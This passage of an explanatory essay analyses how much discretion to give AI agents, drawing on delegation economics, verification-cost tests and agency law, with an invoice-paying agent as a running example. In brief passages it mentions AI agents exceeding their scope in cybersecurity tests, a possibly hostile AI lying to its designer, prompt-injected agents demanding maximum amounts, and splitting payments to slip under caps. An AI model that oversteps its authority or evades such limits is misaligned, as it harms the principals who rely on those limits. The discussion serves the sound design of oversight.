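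The shape of the limit also depends on alignment. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) find in *Optimal delegation* that an unbroken range of permitted actions is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Otherwise, the principal may do better by removing options from the middle. Anesi and Seidmann note that this work also shows that the better-aligned agent can deserve less discretion when bias varies with the circumstances.

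### When keeping control wastes the agent's knowledge

The company could also ask the agent for a recommendation and make the decision itself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a principal should instead delegate to a better-informed agent, unless their interests differ greatly relative to the principal's own uncertainty. Foerster and Habermacher explain that delegation avoids the loss of information that comes with communication.

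The packing film example shows how that happens. If the company knows that the agent inflates its recommendations by $10,000, it will subtract $10,000. The agent then has a reason to add $20,000, the company to subtract $20,000, and so on, until exact figures carry no information. If the company cannot check the forecasts, the agent can credibly convey only whether the right order is above or below $30,000. The company would then order $65,000 or $15,000 and lose an average of $370 a month, compared with $120 if it gave the agent full freedom.

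Dessein also finds that keeping a right of veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An approval prompt is a veto, so this result counts against asking a clerk to approve orders that only the agent understands. The result applies less well when the clerk also has useful information, such as that a bank account was opened yesterday. It may also apply less well to AI agents because their bias is uncertain. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, find that when the principal does not know an expert's bias, asking for advice and keeping control can be better than delegating.

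Keeping control can also reduce how much the agent learns. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An overloaded manager may keep formal authority over a hundred projects but approve whatever the staff propose. In their model, the principal and the agent each choose how hard to investigate, and a principal who finds the answer overrules the agent. If she overrules the agent 60% of the time, the agent's research affects the decision only the other 40% of the time, so the agent does less of it. Giving the agent the formal right to decide makes it investigate more, but the principal loses control over the result.

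In Aghion and Tirole's model, whether discretion should shrink as stakes rise depends on why the principal delegates. If she delegates to make the job attractive to the agent, she should hand over the decisions that matter little to her and a lot to the agent, and keep the ones that matter a lot to her. If she delegates to encourage the agent to investigate, the effect of higher stakes is unclear. Losing control harms her more, but if she keeps control she will also investigate and overrule more often, which discourages the agent further. Aghion and Tirole also predict that, whatever the stakes, she should keep the decisions she already understands well, because she needs the agent's research less.

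They also describe an arrangement in which the agent can start without approval and the principal can stop the work later at some cost. She then stops it only when the loss would be large, and the agent stays more motivated than if it needed approval first.

An AI agent may not respond like an employee, because reading another forty forecasts is no burden to it. But it could behave similarly if its training rewarded short runs and reviewers usually replaced its answers anyway.

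### AI agents that may be hostile

The agents in these models have goals that differ slightly from their principals'. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) instead considers an AI that either wants to help or wants to do as much harm as possible. It advises a designer on which patients should receive a risky treatment. The designer cannot tell which kind of AI it is, and controls only which patient characteristics it can use. The AI can lie about who needs treatment, but its claims must fit the data the designer already has.

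Suppose that 25% of patients need the treatment, and that each correct treatment does one unit of good and each needless one does one unit of harm. If the AI can use only a characteristic that singles out 1% of patients, it can do at most 0.01 units of good or harm per patient. If it can single out 25% of them, the maximum good and the maximum harm both rise to 0.25. Because the best and worst cases grow at the same rate, a designer who goes by a weighted average of the two should give the AI as much influence as could be useful if the best case gets more than half the weight, and none if it gets less.

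Doubling the value of every outcome would not change that decision. But if a needless treatment did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best case would need more than four-fifths of the weight. As in Holmström's model, the decision depends on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other, not on the overall scale of the stakes.

A partial limit can be best for groups in which about half the patients need treatment, because a hostile AI has more room to lie about those groups. As the designer becomes more pessimistic, they should first stop relying on the AI for groups where the existing data nearly settle whether to treat, and do so last for the groups closest to an even split.

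*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines how well aligned an AI has to be before delegation makes sense. To hand over every possible decision, a principal must trust the AI's beliefs completely and share its values almost exactly. Handing over one kind of decision requires much less, because the AI's greater accuracy can make up for some misalignment.

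In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob knows one of the values that the box does not contain, and if he shared her interests, letting him choose would earn her 2.33 on average. But opening the box also gives Bob a private bonus of 4 or a private cost of 3, which distorts his choices and reduces her average to 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

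If the contents of the box were a hundred times larger and Bob's private interest stayed the same, that interest would no longer change any of his decisions. Alice would get 233 by delegating and 200 by deciding herself. Higher stakes therefore favour delegation when the agent's private interest does not grow with them.

Herrmann and colleagues add a third factor, reach, which is the set of options an agent can access. An agent that is no wiser or better aligned than its principal can still be worth using if it can reach better options, but it may also encounter worse ones.

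They also note that, as the stakes rise, trial and error becomes less useful for learning whether to delegate. The company can let its agent place small orders for a year and see how they turn out, but it can't do that with an order that might bankrupt it. It will therefore know less about how the agent behaves in the cases that matter most, and under Bergemann and colleagues' formula, greater uncertainty about the bias means a lower cap.

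### What real agents may not satisfy

Most of these results assume that the agent knows the right action. If the packing-film agent also made random errors of about $27,000 in a typical month, giving it full freedom would be no better than having it always order $50,000 of film. An agent can also misjudge the stakes, as Claude did in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

In the models, bias is also a stable preference. Herrmann and colleagues assume both sides consistently maximise expected value, and argue their results are still a useful benchmark. Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make AI systems' choices more coherent. But in Anthropic's tests, a reminder about scope lost much of its effect within three turns, which is hard to describe with a single value of the bias, b.

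Prompt injection fits even less well. An agent that follows a fraudster's instructions might ask for as much as the cap allows, whatever the right amount is. Bergemann and colleagues' formula does not cover this case, because it requires every possible bias to be smaller than the cap.

A cap also requires actions that can be ranked by size, as sums of money can. Deleting a folder is not a larger version of reading it, so a coding agent's permissions are more like Anesi and Seidmann's short list of options than Holmström's range. The cap may also fail if the agent can split one large purchase into several smaller ones.

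Holmström's principal also cannot find out which action is right, whereas the company can often pay someone to check. A ten-minute phone call costs about $5 whether the payment is $20 or $200,000. Because that cost does not grow with the stakes, s no longer cancels out.

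## How does the ability to check the work change the answer?

A check before the agent acts is worth making if p × q × L is greater than c, where p is the chance the action is wrong, q is the share of wrong actions the check catches, L is the loss from a wrong action, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose 1% of the agent's payments are wrong and a clerk spends $2 of working time on each check. If the clerk catches 90% of the errors, the check is worth making when a wrong payment would lose more than about $222. If the clerk catches only 15%, that threshold rises to about $1,333.

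Stakes matter in this test only because the cost of checking is fixed at $2. If that cost rose in proportion to the payment, stakes would again make no difference, as in Holmström's model. For example, a check that costs 1% of the payment and catches 90% of errors would never be worthwhile for this agent, because it would save only 0.9% of the payment on average.

The value of q depends on which errors the agent makes. A second model might catch 90% of errors overall, but if it misreads a fuel surcharge the same way the agent does, q is zero for that mistake. Each additional check is also worth less. After a first check has caught 90% of the errors, only about 0.1% of payments are still wrong, so a second check that costs $5 and catches 90% of the rest is worth its cost only for payments above about $5,600.

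False alarms further increase the payment size at which a check is worthwhile. If the clerk wrongly stops 5% of correct payments and each one costs $20 to sort out, the average cost of a check rises from $2 to about $3. The better clerk is then worth using for payments above about $332, and the worse one for payments above about $1,990.

Higher stakes do not justify every check, even a cheap one, because some false alarms cost more when the payment is larger. Suppose suppliers give a 2% discount for prompt payment, a clerk wrongly delays 10% of correct payments, and a wrong payment loses the whole amount. The clerk who catches 90% of errors is worth using for payments above about $285. The clerk who catches 15% is not worth using for payments of any size, because the delays lose an average of 0.198% of the amount in discounts, while catching errors saves an average of 0.15%.

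### A threshold with an escape clause

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2016), Halac and Yared add a check to Holmström's model. The agent still knows more than the principal and wants to spend too much, but the principal can pay to learn what the agent knows. If the check is cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent can choose any amount up to the threshold. If it needs a lot more, it can request a check, and the principal approves the right amount.

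Many organisations already use such rules. Division managers often have a budget limit but can ask headquarters to raise it if they document the project. Salespeople may offer discounts up to a certain percentage and need a supervisor's approval for larger ones. Germany's fiscal rule once had an escape clause for general economic disturbances, but since 2010 the clause has covered only natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control. Parliament must approve both the use of the clause and a plan to pay down the extra deficit.

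The packing film order shows how an escape clause changes the effect of stakes. Suppose a clerk can find the right order by spending an hour on the sales forecasts, which costs $30. The agent still wants to order $10,000 too much, and the right order is still equally likely to be anything from nothing to $100,000. With s at $12,000, the best threshold is $5,000, and the company should check when the right order is above $10,000. If the right order is $8,000, the agent orders $5,000, a mistake that costs about $11. If the right order is $10,000, the mistake costs $30, the same as the clerk's hour.

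| s | Better of a cap and an escape clause | Average loss, including checks | Average loss with a $90,000 cap alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | $90,000 cap, no checks | $10 | $10 |
| $12,000 | $5,000 threshold, check if the right order is above $10,000 | $28 | $104 |
| $1.2 million | $500 threshold, check if the right order is above $1,000 | $30 | $10,400 |

Once the company can check, higher stakes do reduce what the agent should do alone, and the change is sudden. If s is just under $3,000, the company should use the $90,000 cap and never check. If s is just over $3,000, the threshold falls to $10,000 and the company should check whenever the right order is above $20,000. But with a check, the agent can also order $100,000 when that is the right amount, which the cap always prevented.

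The agent in this example has no real choice below the threshold, since it never wants to order less than $10,000. It would have some choice if large orders were more common. For instance, if an order twice as large were twice as likely and a check cost $93, the best threshold would be $50,000, and a check would take place when the right order is above about $59,000.

Halac and Yared also show that checking every request is never optimal, however little a check costs. An agent that tends to overspend has little reason to ask for less than it needs, so a very small request is good evidence that the amount isn't excessive, and the company can save the cost of checking it. Checking large requests also restrains the agent on smaller ones, because it can no longer pretend that a moderate need is a large one.

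The model also covers an agent that always wants the maximum, as an agent following a fraudster's instructions might. Letting such an agent choose its own amount has no value. If checking is worthwhile at all, the best rule is to allow a single amount without a check and to check anything larger.

### When checks cost more

An escape clause for the packing film stops being worthwhile when a check costs more than $120, the average monthly loss from letting the agent order freely. Halac and Yared find that the company can still gain by checking only middle-sized orders.

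Suppose a check costs $130. The agent needs one to order between $40,000 and $80,000, but can order less than that, or between $80,000 and $90,000, without one. In a month when the right order is $45,000, the agent would order $55,000 if it were free to. A check would expose the excess, so the agent orders $40,000, which is closer to $55,000 than $80,000 is. The possibility of a check therefore restrains the agent even in months when nobody carries one out, and the company pays for no checks in the 30% of months when the right order is above $70,000. By Halac and Yared's formula, this arrangement saves about $6 a month compared with the cap alone.

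To make the rule work, however, the company must sometimes approve an order it knows is too large. If the right order is $65,000, the agent could avoid the check by ordering $80,000. To prevent that, the company has to let it order $70,000 after a check, even though the clerk has found that $65,000 is right, and few finance directors would agree to that. Halac and Yared show that if a company can't commit to such approvals, checking only the middle no longer works, and a threshold with an escape clause is best whenever checking is worthwhile. Most companies probably can't make that commitment. Checking only the middle would also be dangerous if the agent might be following a fraudster's instructions, since it could order $90,000 without a check.

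If the principal always approves the right amount after a check, the agent has nothing to lose by asking, so it may request a check when it needs only slightly more than the threshold. Halac and Yared suggest that the principal may want to make the agent give something up for each request. A company could do this by limiting the number of requests its AI agent can make each week.

Halac and Yared assume that a check always reveals the truth. They expect their results to hold if checks are accurate enough, but a very inaccurate check uses resources without helping. Silva (2020), in *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence*, examines related models in which the principal gains nothing from the ability to commit in advance. This may no longer be true when the evidence is imperfect, so a company with unreliable checks may have more reason to fix its rules beforehand.

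### A rule for the invoice agent

The company with the invoices could set separate thresholds for different kinds of payment. Suppose a check costs $5 and catches 90% of errors. For bank accounts the company has used before, suppose 1% of payments are wrong, nearly all of them duplicates, and the company again recovers 95% of the money at a cost of $50. Checking first is then worthwhile above about $10,000. For new bank details, suppose 2% of payments go to fraudsters and the company recovers only 10% of the money. Checking first is then worthwhile above about $250.

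A single threshold would be too high for one group or too low for the other. At $10,000, the agent could send $9,000 to a fraudster without anyone confirming the payment. At $250, the clerk would spend most of the day confirming payments to suppliers the company has used for years. Both thresholds should apply to the total going to an account, so that a large payment can't avoid confirmation by being split into smaller ones.

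The check should also end in the right payment, so the clerk should be able to correct the amount. If the agent proposes to pay $6,000 on a bill that should be $5,400, a clerk who can only refuse leaves the supplier unpaid. Correcting the amount differs importantly from the veto in Dessein's model, where the principal does not learn the right answer before deciding.

### Checking before and after the act

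A check after the agent acts can save only what the company can still recover, so its value is p × q × r × L, where r is the recoverable share. For a $6,000 payment with a 1% chance of error and a check that catches 90% of errors, checking before the payment saves $54 on average. At the recovery rates above, checking afterwards saves about $51 if the error is a duplicate, but only $5.40 if the money went to a fraudster. If the company can't recover anything, the later check saves nothing on that payment, even if it was $200,000.

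Later checks don't delay correct payments, and they let a clerk review a week's payments together. Some errors are easier to see afterwards, such as when a supplier complains that no money has arrived. The $10,000 threshold for known accounts depends on a later check, because someone has to notice a duplicate payment before the company can ask for it back.

A later check can also prevent the next mistake. A clerk who finds the fuel surcharge error in the first week can stop it from recurring, even if the company never recovers that week's overpayments. This doesn't help with a rare, irreversible action, such as an acquisition, because the company may never make another.

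The prospect of a later check can also improve human agents' behaviour. *Auditing versus monitoring and the role of commitment* compares monitoring with auditing, in which the principal can see the outcome before deciding how hard to check. The principal prefers auditing if she can commit in advance to how much checking she will do. If she can't, she strictly prefers monitoring when the agent's effort matters enough. A company that promises to review payments every Friday but skips busy weeks lacks this commitment.

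In theory, a principal who could impose unlimited punishment would hardly need to check, because even a tiny chance of discovery would deter everyone. Halac and Yared consider this implausible, and add that it is hard for anyone to confirm that a principal really chose at random whom to check. Deterrence is a doubtful reason to check an AI agent, which loses no bonus when someone finds a mistake and may not remember the mistake later. For most AI agents, checking the work afterward is useful mainly for repairing damage and finding recurring errors.

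### Who decides how much to check

So far the test has counted the company's full loss, but the clerk who checks the work may bear only part of it. If the clerk bears a tenth of the loss but does all the checking, a $2 check that catches 90% of errors is worth making for the company when its possible loss is above $222, but for the clerk only when that loss is above $2,222.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to check the result. The worker's best choice is always to do the task by hand, delegate it without checking, or delegate it and check. A small difference in skill can abruptly change which option is best. In this model, delegating everything can be rational for the worker and still harm the institution.

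In their main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65% of the time. Success is worth 14 points more than failure to the worker and 26 points more to the institution. If a worker is poor at checking and the task takes 2.5 points of effort, the worker gains 1.1 points by delegating without checking, losing 1.4 points through the lower success rate but saving the 2.5 points of effort. The institution loses 2.6 points through the lower success rate and saves only 0.75, because it bears 30% of the burden of the effort, so it is 1.85 points worse off.

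A better AI system can make this worse. Suppose a faster worker needs only 1 point of effort to do the task by hand. At 65% accuracy, delegating without a check would cost this worker more than it saved, so the worker doesn't delegate. If the AI system improves to 70%, the expected cost falls to 0.7 points and the worker delegates. The institution then loses 1 point compared with work by hand. A worker who becomes slightly better at checking can cause a similar loss by starting to delegate before the checks are good enough.

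These losses occur only if the AI system is less accurate than the worker. If it is more accurate, delegating without a check raises the success rate and saves effort, so the institution gains too. The institution may still want more checking than the worker does, because it has more to lose from the remaining errors.

Huang and colleagues show how to fit their model to data, using one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases. A case counted as correct only if the diagnosis matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. By that standard, the clinician was right in 17 cases alone and 15 with the AI system's help, and the AI system alone was right in 14. The help cut the clinician's time per case by about a third. Under the model, these figures imply that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI system's errors. The two-case drop in the clinician's score could easily be chance, and the researchers present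 the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the model.

Researchers have found that when workers are paid for visible checking, more of them check and fewer delegate in ways that harm the institution, though the effect varies with skill. A company could try this with clerks who approve bills, but it would need more evidence than a click on "approve", because a clerk can click without reading the bill.

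In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) considers what happens when many people make this choice, and describes five strategies that range from rebuilding the AI system's reasoning for oneself to accepting its output by default. One strategy, selective offloading, resembles the p·q·L test because the user delegates low-stakes tasks and saves careful checking for high-stakes ones. But Hila expects people who care mostly about how much they produce to drift towards accepting everything. Fluent output looks competent even when it is wrong, so users have to find the errors themselves, which is harder when they know little about the subject.

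Hila argues that these individually sensible choices can add up to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if everyone checked but each person gains by not checking. Suppose two departments share a supplier list, and checking a new entry costs a department $5 and saves each department $4. Each check saves $8 in total, but the department that makes it loses $1, so neither has a reason to check alone. Hila proposes institutional norms that commit everyone to a standard. The argument is theoretical and does not show how common such situations are, but it suggests that a company should set its checking rules centrally if departments rely on each other's work.

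### High stakes and weak checks

The $200,000 consultancy on safety procedures is still the hardest case among the company's invoices. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the advice is worthless, and that another consultancy would review it for $5,000 but recognise only 10% of bad reports. The review isn't worth buying, because it would save only $1,000 on average, less than its fee. An approval prompt costs less but would catch even fewer bad reports.

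One option is to break the task into parts that someone can check, which Tomašev and colleagues call contract-first decomposition. A principal delegates a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and otherwise keeps dividing it until each part suits an available check, such as an automated test. A company that can't judge its consultants' advice can still find out whether they visited every site and whether they copied another client's plan. If skipped visits and copied plans account for three-fifths of bad reports and a clerk can catch 90% of them for $300, the check saves $5,400 on average.

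The other bad reports would still pass. Consultants can visit every site and write an original plan that makes the factory more dangerous, and checking the parts separately wouldn't reveal the danger. Dividing a task also takes work, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, predictable tasks of little importance, these procedures can take more effort than the task is worth. The $60 telephone bill is probably one such task.

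The company can also make the decision easier to reverse. If it holds back a quarter of the fee for two years, it risks $150,000 instead of $200,000 on flaws that appear in that time. It could also try the new procedures in one warehouse first, which would limit the harm to its staff if the advice is bad. Similarly, a coding agent can release a change to 1% of users before everyone else. Delay has drawbacks, though, and some actions, such as sending a confidential file to a competitor, can't be done on a small scale or temporarily.

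If neither approach works, the company can withhold the decision from the agent. Suppose the agent saves $30 on each bill compared with a clerk who never makes mistakes, and 1% of its payments are wrong. With no check, the company should use the clerk when a mistake would cost more than $3,000. Checking each bill for $2 raises that limit to only about $3,300 if the check catches 15% of errors, but to $28,000 if it catches 90%. A check that catches most errors can therefore justify giving the agent much larger decisions.

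Real clerks make mistakes. If the clerk were wrong half as often as the agent, the limit without a check would double to $6,000. With the 90% check, the agent would make fewer uncaught errors than the clerk and be the better choice at any size. In the consultancy case, the finance director may be no better than the agent at judging safety advice. If so, taking the decision away from the agent would only add delay. The company would do better to ask someone who understands warehouse safety, or to postpone the purchase until it finds one.

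## What does agency law expect of an agent whose act has large consequences?

Agency law covers people who act for others, such as a buyer for a shop or a daughter who manages her mother's savings. Courts often decide whether an agent was entitled to do something the agent's instructions never mentioned. US judges rely heavily on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors. It isn't a statute, and states can depart from it.

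### Actual authority

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority to do something if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants it to. The agent must hold the belief and have good reason for it. It therefore lacks authority if it knows the principal would object, even when the instruction is loosely worded, or if it sincerely misreads a clear instruction.

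Section 2.02 also authorizes acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's goal. H2O's *Agency* (2025), part of an online casebook, gives the example of a driver who takes a package across the country for a principal. The driver may buy fuel at the principal's expense but may not sell a house.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services that cost $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do so, because the boss stressed the urgency and gave no other directions. A $5,000 chartered plane would also have got the document there on time, but few assistants could reasonably believe that the boss wanted that.

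An official comment to section 2.02, headed "Consequences of act for principal", lists three types of act that a reasonable agent should assume the principal did not authorise, even when the instructions leave room for discretion. They are crimes and other legal wrongs, acts that offer the principal no prospect of economic advantage, and acts whose legal consequences are significant and separate from the transaction the principal asked for. For example, an agent that borrows money for its principal should hesitate before pledging the principal's property as security.

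In agency law, an act's consequences are evidence of whether the principal meant to authorize it. People leave small steps unsaid because they expect the agent to work them out, but they usually mention a step that could lose them their house. The larger or stranger the consequences, the less likely the principal meant to authorize the act but forgot to say so.

Justice Abramson (2012) applied the comment for the Kentucky Supreme Court in *Ping v. Beverly Enterprises, Inc.* Alma Duncan had given her daughter, Donna Ping, a power of attorney, a document that lets one person act for another. It covered Duncan's finances, her medical care, and "any, all, and every act" that Duncan could do herself. After Duncan had a stroke, Ping moved her into a nursing home and signed the admission papers without reading them. One was an optional agreement to settle disputes by private arbitration instead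 of in court. When Ping sued over her mother's death, the nursing home tried to enforce the agreement.

The court held that Ping had no authority to sign the arbitration agreement. It read the general words of the power of attorney as covering only what was needed to manage Duncan's property and health care, and Duncan's admission to the nursing home did not depend on the agreement. Abramson noted that other courts had upheld such agreements when the nursing home made them a condition of admission. The principal loses the same right to sue in both cases, but when admission depends on the agreement, the agent can't do what the principal asked without giving up that right.

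A case about roof shingles shows the same distinction. Roofers had to open the shingle packages to install the shingles, and the wrapping had an arbitration clause printed on it. A federal appeals court held that the clause bound the homeowners who had hired the roofers. The American Law Institute (2018) reports that the court cited another comment to section 2.02, under which an agent may normally "proceed in the usual and ordinary way".

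Courts don't always read broad words narrowly. According to the National Law Review, a Kentucky appeals court later found that a power of attorney with no stated limits did cover an arbitration agreement. The Kentucky Supreme Court had meanwhile adopted a stricter rule that required express permission to give up the right to sue. The US Supreme Court rejected that rule because it singled out arbitration agreements (SCOTUSblog, *Kindred Nursing Centers Limited Partnership v. Clark*, 2017). That ruling rested on a federal arbitration statute, so it does not settle how courts should read a power of attorney in other matters.

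The Restatement's standard also applies to what the agent believes at the moment it acts. DeMott (2015) explains in *Defining agency and its scope* that an agent must interpret its instructions in light of what the principal would want now. If a company told its agent in January to order everything from one supplier, and that supplier starts missing deliveries in June, the agent should doubt whether the instruction still holds.

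### Acts that need more than a general instruction

Some laws list acts that a general grant of authority never includes. Michigan's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), a version of a model law, requires an agent to have express permission to make a gift, change who benefits from an insurance policy, create or end a trust, or pass its authority to someone else. These acts can shrink the principal's property or undo plans for who will inherit it.

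The list sorts acts by type, regardless of size. Under the model law, an agent with general authority can sell the principal's house for $400,000 but can't give a nephew $500. The sale could be a worse mistake, but unlike the gift, it brings the principal money.

In Colorado, *C.R.S. Section 15-14-740* limits the gifts an agent can make under general authority to an annual federal amount for each recipient, which is $19,000 in 2026, unless the power of attorney provides otherwise. The total can still be large, since an agent could give ten relatives $190,000 between them. A company could combine express permission with caps for its invoice agent by requiring that permission for advances, loans and changes to bank details, and then capping whatever it permits.

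Company officers face a more flexible limit. A president can usually make contracts in the ordinary course of business but needs the board's approval for extraordinary ones, such as selling the main factory. What counts as extraordinary depends on the company. A $2 million aircraft lease may be routine for an airline but would be extraordinary for a bakery. In *Lee v. Jenkins Brothers* (1959), a company president had allegedly promised a manager a pension. A federal appeals court treated the president's apparent authority to do so as a question of fact, which depended on factors including the amount, the company's size and its usual way of doing business.

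This test adjusts to the business better than a fixed cap does, but software can't enforce the word "extraordinary". The company could approximate the test with a rule that the agent must ask before paying any supplier more than three times the largest sum that supplier has received. The rule would also need to limit total payments, so that the agent couldn't get around it by splitting a payment.

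An agent who notices that an instruction is unclear, and can reach the principal in time, should ask. The agent needs a reasonable belief about what the principal wants, and a risky guess is hard to defend when a phone call would have settled the matter. When Anthropic's user told a coding agent to "cancel my job", the agent should have asked which job, because the user was there to answer.

The duty doesn't extend to every small doubt. Suppose an agent is 90% sure the principal would approve a payment, and asking would take $5 of someone's time. By the earlier test for when a check is worth its cost, the agent should ask about a $150,000 payment but not about a $20 one, even if a wrong payment would lose the whole amount.

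The exception is an unforeseen emergency in which the agent can't practicably reach the principal. The agent may then do what it reasonably believes necessary to prevent a substantial loss. The law allows this because almost any principal would want the loss prevented, so the lack of an instruction is poor evidence that the principal would object. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a related doctrine, agency of necessity, that does not depend on the principal's consent.

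Courts enforce the condition that the agent be unable to reach the principal. In *Springer v Great Western Railway*, an English case decided in 1920, a railway company sold a load of tomatoes that were spoiling after bad weather and a strike had delayed them. The owner won damages because the railway could have contacted him first. If an AI agent can't reach anyone at 3 a.m. but the decision can wait until 8 a.m. without much loss, there is no emergency.

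### What outsiders can rely on

A principal may have to honour a contract that the agent had no actual authority to make. An agent has apparent authority when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent can act for the principal. H2O's *Apparent Authority* (2024) stresses that the agent can't create this authority by its own acts. The nursing home in the *Ping* case lost on this point too, because Duncan had done nothing to suggest that her daughter had more power than the document gave her.

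DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, points out that private limits on an agent's authority do not bind outsiders who are unaware of them. Suppose the company tells its suppliers that the agent handles routine orders, but its software caps each order at $1,000. If a fault lets through a $4,000 order for packing film, the supplier can probably hold the company to it. If the company then withdraws the agent's authority, it should also tell its suppliers, because apparent authority lasts until outsiders can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized.

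*Agency Law and Contract Formation* (2001) explains such rules by asking who could have avoided the unwanted contract most cheaply. For routine orders, that is usually the principal, because the company can fix its software once, whereas 400 suppliers would each have to check every order. For a single $150,000 agreement, a call from the supplier costs almost nothing compared with the risk, so it is fairer to expect the supplier to ask. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* reaches a similar result by arguing on moral grounds that a principal who benefits from using an agent should bear the foreseeable costs, including contracts that an outsider would likely make with someone in the agent's position.

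The company can reduce the problem by making the agent's limits visible. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes credentials that let outsiders verify what an AI agent may do and on whose behalf. A supplier who can see a $1,000 cap can't reasonably believe that the agent may promise $150,000. But a fraudster who can see the cap can send a bill for $999 to stay under it.

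The principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Approval can be silent, as when the principal knowingly keeps the benefits of a deal, but it normally requires knowledge of the important facts. The American Law Institute describes a case in which an agent broke a federal telemarketing law. The court found that the principal had not ratified the agent's acts, because the principal neither knew of the violation nor had information that should have led it to investigate. A principal must accept or reject a transaction as a whole.

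### A $150,000 advance

Suppose the finance director has told the invoice agent to "keep suppliers happy". The company's film supplier, annoyed by two late payments, asks for a $150,000 advance on next year's orders and offers nothing in return.

Companies usually keep suppliers happy by paying on time and answering questions quickly. The advance would be an interest-free loan. At a 5% rate, it would cost the company about $3,750 in interest if the supplier worked it off evenly over the year. If the supplier went bankrupt in the first month, the company could lose nearly all of the advance. The advance seems to offer no economic advantage, and it creates a risk separate from paying bills. The agent lacks authority to make it and should ask the director.

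A 3% discount would save $4,500 and make the advance slightly profitable, but the company would still be lending $150,000 without security, so the agent should ask. If the director had approved a $140,000 advance to the same supplier in each of the last two Januaries, though, the agent might reasonably treat this one as routine and go ahead without asking.

If the supplier threatens on Friday night to cancel Monday's delivery, the agent should try to phone the director. If nobody answers and a stoppage would be expensive, it might pay $12,000 for Monday's film to the supplier's usual account. It shouldn't send the full advance, because $12,000 is enough to prevent the loss. A fraudster would also claim the payment was urgent, so an agent's emergency powers need a spending limit.

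Suppose the agent promises the advance without asking. Whether the supplier can enforce the promise depends mainly on what the company led the supplier to believe about the agent's authority. A letter stating that the agent "handles payments" probably isn't enough, since few people who handle payments have authority to lend $150,000. The supplier's case would be much stronger if the company had honoured a $100,000 advance that the agent arranged in the spring. If the director learns of the promise on Monday, she should object at once. If she knows the terms and accepts the discount, she will probably have ratified the whole deal.

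### The legal status of AI agents

The analysis so far treats the invoice agent like a human clerk, but a comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement states that a computer program can't be an agent, only a tool of whoever uses it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls this the apparent consensus but cites scholars who challenge it. The law firm Thomson Geer notes that AI agents have no legal personality, so they can't owe duties, make contracts or be sued in their own name.

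Treating an AI agent as only a tool may leave the company worse off. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, principals who want to escape liability usually argue that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. If the agent is a tool, the first argument succeeds but does not help, because the company itself has made the promise. The second argument may not be available. Most US states also have a law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

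The company could still argue that the promise was a mistake and that the supplier knew it. But in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate. The judges decided whether the party that profited had known of a mistake by looking at what its programmer knew when writing the software. This approach is hard to apply to a language model, because no programmer chose the payment in advance.

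Chatbot disputes suggest that businesses will struggle to blame their software. Desai and Riedl mention Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a passenger a fare the airline did not want to offer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It ordered compensation for negligent misrepresentation without having to decide whether a chatbot can be an agent. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in the Syracuse Journal of Science & Technology Law, proposes applying apparent authority in such cases, which depends on what the business led customers to believe its chatbot could do. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit likewise expects courts to ask whether the company that deployed an AI agent authorised the agent's conduct.

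Scholars disagree about how far to take the analogy between AI systems and human agents. Bellia, whom *Governing AI Agents* cites, argues that a relationship between a person and a bot with actual authority would be unrecognisable as agency. Bayern thinks agency law needlessly complicates the response to unexpected acts by algorithms. *Governing AI Agents* suggests a possible compromise, in which the case for applying agency law gets stronger as the system becomes more autonomous. The case would then be stronger for an agent that negotiates advances than for a script that pays the same rent every month.

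Another difficulty is that an AI agent may have several masters. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape its behaviour, so it is not loyal to any single party. For instance, the invoice agent might favour a payment service that its developer owns. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) agrees that agency law lacks adequate tools for this problem, but wants to adapt the law instead of abandoning it.

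The test of reasonable belief is also hard to apply to software, because what a model says may not show what it believes. After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic conceded that it had been too quick to infer its models' beliefs from their statements. A court could avoid this problem by asking what a reasonable person with the same information would have believed, but it would still have to decide how much of what the agent had read should count as that information.

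Liability can't deter an AI agent. A human agent who exceeds their authority may lose their job, owe the principal damages, or have to compensate an outsider for claiming powers they lacked. Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. The company and the developer can still pay damages, which gives them a reason to set better limits.

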